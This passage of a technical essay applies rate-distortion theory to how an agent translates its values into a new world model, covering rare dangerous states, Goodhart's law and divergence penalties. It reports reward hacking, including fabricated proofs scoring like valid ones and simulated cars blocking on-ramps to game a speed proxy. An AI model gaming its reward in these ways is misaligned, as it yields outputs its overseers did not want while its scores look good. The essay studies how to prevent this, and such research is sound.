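A natural latent may also exist and miss what the agent values. In the four-bit world, suppose X₁ contains all four bits and X₂ contains a copy of the three pattern bits. The pattern bits are then an exact natural latent, which does not include the value bit. If X₂ contained a copy of the value bit instead, the value bit would be the natural latent. The theorem identifies information that is present in more than one part of the world, but an agent can care about information that is present in only one.

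Someone also has to choose the two parts and what to measure in them. For the diamond agent, the parts could be two halves of a crystal. If the measurements cover only how the atoms bond, both models predict the same readings, and the translation counts a crystal of carbon-14 as diamond. If the measurements include weight, the models' predictions differ because carbon-14 is about a sixth heavier than ordinary carbon, so the theorem no longer applies.

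## Average loss, rare states and how much loss to accept

Rate-distortion theory limits the *average* distortion, so the best bridge may represent a rare state very badly. The source distribution determines which states are rare, and changing it can change the best bridge as much as changing the distortion measure can.

Suppose that 999 of 1,000 equally likely fine states are safe and one is dangerous, and that confusing the two kinds has a distortion of 1. A bridge that maps every state to "safe" has a rate of zero and an average distortion of 0.001. It is the best bridge for every β below log₂ 999, or about 10. If half of the states were dangerous, the best bridge would at least roughly distinguish the two kinds for any β above zero.

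### Where the source distribution comes from

The agent could use the fine model's prior, which covers every state the model allows, but the states the agent cares about may be a tiny part of it. If one arrangement of carbon atoms in a million were a diamond, a bridge that labels nothing as diamond would be best for every β below about 20. Wolpert and colleagues use the probability that a scientist will want to simulate the system from a given starting state, which reflects interest as well as frequency.

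The states the agent has met so far are easy to sample, but they leave gaps. An agent that has only handled ordinary carbon has no carbon-14 crystals in its records. A state with zero probability adds nothing to the rate or the average distortion, so the theory does not constrain how the bridge treats it.

For an agent that acts on its translated utility, the most relevant states are the ones it will bring about. These depend on its plans, which depend on the bridge. Rosas leaves open what to average the loss over, allowing recorded experience, a distribution that the designer picks, or the states and actions that a policy produces. The experiments weight every state-action pair equally.

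### One error in a thousand

Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 equally likely states have a utility of 1 and the rest have a utility of 0. A bridge assigns the correct utility to every state except one, to which it assigns 1 instead of 0. Its average loss is 0.001.

An agent that picks a state at random will land on the misrated state one time in a thousand, or one time in eleven if it picks only among the eleven states with the highest translated utility. If the misrated state is also slightly easier to reach than the other ten, the agent will choose it every time and get a utility of 0 when it could have had 1.

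The opposite error has the same average loss but is nearly harmless. If the bridge marks one of the ten good states as worthless, the agent can go to one of the other nine.

So acting on a translated utility changes the distribution under which the agent judged the bridge to be good. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises it. A follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* treats the law as the reason pointing an AI at human values is hard, because an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimise.

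*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The misrated state is a regressional case, where selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score. Carbon-14 could be an extremal case, where optimisation leads to unusual states in which the score no longer tracks value.

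The same mechanism appears in language model training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a reward score compresses features such as truthfulness, tone and safety, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. Training then amplifies these mistakes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this requires no knowledge of the weakness, because keeping the outputs with high scores is enough. But compression alone doesn't make the failure inevitable, since a single score can still rank the options for a particular task perfectly.

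Some lossy bridges rank states perfectly, as the random bridge in the four-bit world did. More generally, if the distortion is the gap between the true utility of the fine state and the old utility of the coarse one, the exponential formula never ranks a worse state above a better one. This is because raising a state's utility can only move its weight towards better coarse states. The risk of misranking comes from bridges that are ordinary functions and from distortion measures that are wrong about some states.

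A little optimisation can help even when a lot of it does harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Original probability | True acceptability | Reward score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the original probabilities, the correlation between score and acceptability is 0.88. Suppose we multiply each probability by 2^(λ × score) and rescale, so that λ measures the strength of optimisation. The average acceptability rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 at λ = 40, because probability shifts from the second output to the first. Once λ reaches the hundreds, probability shifts to the third output and the average falls towards 0.4.

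### Limiting how far the agent moves

One remedy is to keep the agent close to the distribution under which it judged the bridge. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a *base policy*, such as typical human behaviour. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does.

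For a bridge, the translated utility is the proxy. Let p(x) be how often the base policy visits state x, and π(x) how often the new policy does. The shift between them is the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ² = Σ π(x)² / p(x) − 1.

If r is the correlation, their main theorem says that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ],

where each gain is relative to the base policy and in units of that reward's standard deviation under it.

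In the example with ten good states and one misrated state, r is 0.95. An agent that always goes to the misrated state has a χ² of 999, and the theorem guarantees it a true utility of only about 0, which is what it gets. An agent that spreads its visits evenly over the eleven top-rated states has the same translated utility but a χ² of about 90. The theorem guarantees this agent a true utility of at least 0.70, and it gets 0.91.

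Developers who train language models usually penalise the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, which responds less sharply. It is about 10 bits for the first agent and 6.5 for the second. They also usually compare the policies' actions rather than the states those actions lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that slightly lower insulin doses could lead to very different glucose levels.

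They tested the remedy in several simulators. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short journeys. Without a limit, the controlled cars learned to block motorway on-ramps, which let traffic on the motorway flow freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of some decisions, and the glucose proxy put the price of insulin first. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better:

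| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, best penalty on the shift in visits | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented disaster in all three environments. In traffic and glucose control it also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy, but in the pandemic simulator it achieved only about a fifth. These results use the best penalty strength, which one can identify only by measuring the true reward. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but using it requires knowing r. An agent in an ontological crisis knows neither the true reward nor r. If it stays close to familiar states, it also gives up much of what the new physics makes possible.

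A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), uses a max-min approach, which chooses the policy with the best worst case.

### Limits on the worst case

The agent could also limit the distortion of each state instead of the average. In the world with one dangerous state, limiting the chance of error to 0.001 for each state raises the lowest possible rate from zero to 0.0094 bit, and ruling out errors altogether raises it to 0.0114 bit. Protecting the dangerous state adds so little to the rate because the rate is an average and this state hardly ever occurs. It adds much more to the description length, since naming one state in a thousand takes about 10 bits, and every further exception adds more.

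How much a worst-case limit raises the rate also depends on whether it applies to each state's *expected* distortion or to every output. In the four-bit world, the best random bridge already has the same error probability for all sixteen states, so a limit on each state's expected distortion adds nothing to the rate. A limit below 1 on every output rules out all errors, so the rate is the full bit.

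*D-Semifaithful Codes that are Universal over Both Memoryless Sources and Distortion Measures* (Merhav, 2022) studies codes that meet the distortion limit for every sequence of source symbols, not just on average. With long enough blocks, their rate comes arbitrarily close to R(D), even if the designer doesn't know the source distribution. But these codes don't protect each individual state, because the limit applies to the total for a block. With 1,000 states per block and a limit of 0.001 per state, one state in each block can still be completely wrong.

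A designer can choose a criterion between the average and the worst case. *Indirect Rate Distortion Functions with f-Separable Distortion Criterion* (Stavrou, Shkel and Kountouris, 2023) considers measures that apply a function to each error before averaging. If the function is the square, an error of 1 in one state out of 1,000 counts a thousand times as much as an error of 0.001 in every state. *A Rate-Distortion Analysis for Composite Sources Under Subsource-Dependent Fidelity Criteria* (2024) sets separate limits for different parts of the source. Dangerous states could then have a stricter limit than safe ones, but the designer would have to know which states are dangerous.

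If the source distribution is uncertain, the agent can consider a range of distributions and limit the highest average distortion among them. *Nonlinear Information Theory* (2026) defines both the highest and the lowest average for such a range, but its coding theorem uses the lowest, while a cautious agent needs to limit the highest.

An average can still bound the worst case if the source distribution covers every state. Rosas uses this to connect the average with the theorem on value errors. If every state has a probability of at least m, then

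worst-case distortion ≤ average distortion / m,

because the worst state alone contributes at least m times its distortion to the average. With 1,000 equally likely states and an average loss of 0.001, the bound is exactly 1, the loss from the misrated state. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 in every state, the agent would have to reduce the average to 0.0001. With 40-bit fine states, it would need an average of about 10⁻¹³. If any state has zero probability, there is no guarantee at all.

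### Choosing the bridge again

As Wolpert and colleagues note, the best compression of a system generally changes as the system evolves. The agent could therefore work out which states its current plan leads to, use them as the new source distribution, and choose a new bridge before it acts. In the example with the misrated state, the average loss would rise from 0.001 to 1, giving the agent a strong reason to correct the error. But the agent can notice the rise only if it has a verdict on that state that doesn't come from the bridge.

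The process may also cycle. Suppose a short rule misrates two worthless states, and the bridge's description has room for only one exception. When the agent corrects one state, its plan switches to the other. If it then corrects that state, it must drop the first exception, and its plan switches back. Keeping both states in the source distribution reveals the problem, but the agent can solve it only by allowing a longer description. If the agent revises the bridge only after acting, it may also reach a harmful state that it can't leave.

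### The price of one more bit

After settling the distortion measure and the source distribution, the agent still has to decide how much loss to accept. Because the slope of R(D) is −β, a small increase in rate reduces the average distortion by 1/β per bit. In the four-bit world, an extra hundredth of a bit lowers the error probability by about 0.0033 when the error is 11%, but by only 0.0015 when it is 1%. Tishby and colleagues show a similar tradeoff in the information bottleneck, where each further bit of rate adds 1/β bits of information about the relevance variable.

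If each bit of rate lowers the agent's utility by c units, for example by using storage or computing time, the agent should set β to 1/c. The old utility function doesn't determine c. Its scale is also arbitrary, since multiplying all utilities by ten doesn't change any choice between outcomes. But this rescaling also multiplies the distortions by ten, so β = 3 then gives the same bridge that β = 30 gave before. A value of β therefore has no meaning until the unit of utility and the value of c in that unit are fixed.

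Wolpert and colleagues mention three other ways to handle the trade-off: limit the loss and minimise the cost, limit the cost and minimise the loss, or list every option where reducing one would increase the other. In the first two, someone has to choose the limit instead of β, and the third still leaves someone to choose from the list.

### Looking for a natural stopping point

The shape of the curve might determine how much loss to accept. If each added bit reduces the loss a lot up to some point and very little after it, that point is a good place to stop. Strouse and Schwab (2017) use this idea in *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering* to choose the number of groups in a set of data points. They use the deterministic information bottleneck, in which maps are ordinary functions and the trade-off curve has kinks. A kink marks a map that stays optimal over a range of β, so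 the exact value of β matters less. They measure a kink by the angle between the slopes on either side.

With three equally spaced clusters of points, the map with three groups had by far the largest kink. When two of the clusters were closer together, the largest kink was at three groups with moderate smoothing of the data and at two with heavy smoothing, so someone still had to choose the scale of interest.

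Another problem is that the angle depends on the unit of utility. In the four-bit world, with size measured by entropy, the map that copies the value bit is best for every β above 2, which gives a kink of 27 degrees. Multiplying the utilities by ten changes the angle to 79 degrees, although the maps and their ranking stay the same.

Probabilistic bridges with a fixed distortion measure give less guidance on how much loss to accept. As *Root Tracking for Rate-Distortion* (2022) explains, the slope of R(D) changes continuously between the smallest possible distortion and the point where the rate reaches zero, so the curve has no kinks in between. It can have straight segments, where a single β corresponds to many different bridges. *A Communication Optimal Transport Approach to the Computation of Rate Distortion Functions* (2022) gives an example with two source states, with probabilities 0.4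 and 0.6, and three possible outputs. Two of the outputs each represent one source state perfectly and the other with a distortion of 1. The third, which is like a report of "no translation", has a distortion of 0.3 for both.

The curve is straight between average distortions of about 0.14 and 0.25, where β is about 2.6. When β is just above this value, the best bridge always gives one of the two definite verdicts. When β is just below it, the best bridge returns "no translation" about 72% of the time and otherwise gives the verdict that suits the more common state. Lowering β slightly past this value cuts the rate from about 0.38 bit to 0.09. To pick a bridge on the straight segment, an agent has to choose the distortion directly, because all the bridges there have the same β.

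Kinks can occur where the rate reaches zero, but the map there may be a bad one. In the world with one dangerous state in 1,000, the map that calls everything safe is best for every β from 0 to about 10. It ignores the only danger, even though its robustness to changes in β makes it look like a natural choice. The information bottleneck in the four-bit world had a similar plateau, where the best map for every β between 1 and 4 kept the pattern bits and discarded the value bit. A plateau depends on the distortion measure and the source distribution, so any mistakes in them affect it too.

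On a smooth curve such as the one for the value bit, no point stands out from its neighbours, so whoever bears the loss should choose the point, even if someone else saves the bits. When an AI translates a person's values into its own model, a smaller map saves the AI memory and computing time, but the person lives with the errors. If the AI set β considering only its own memory and computing time, it would accept losses that the person would gladly have used more bits to avoid.
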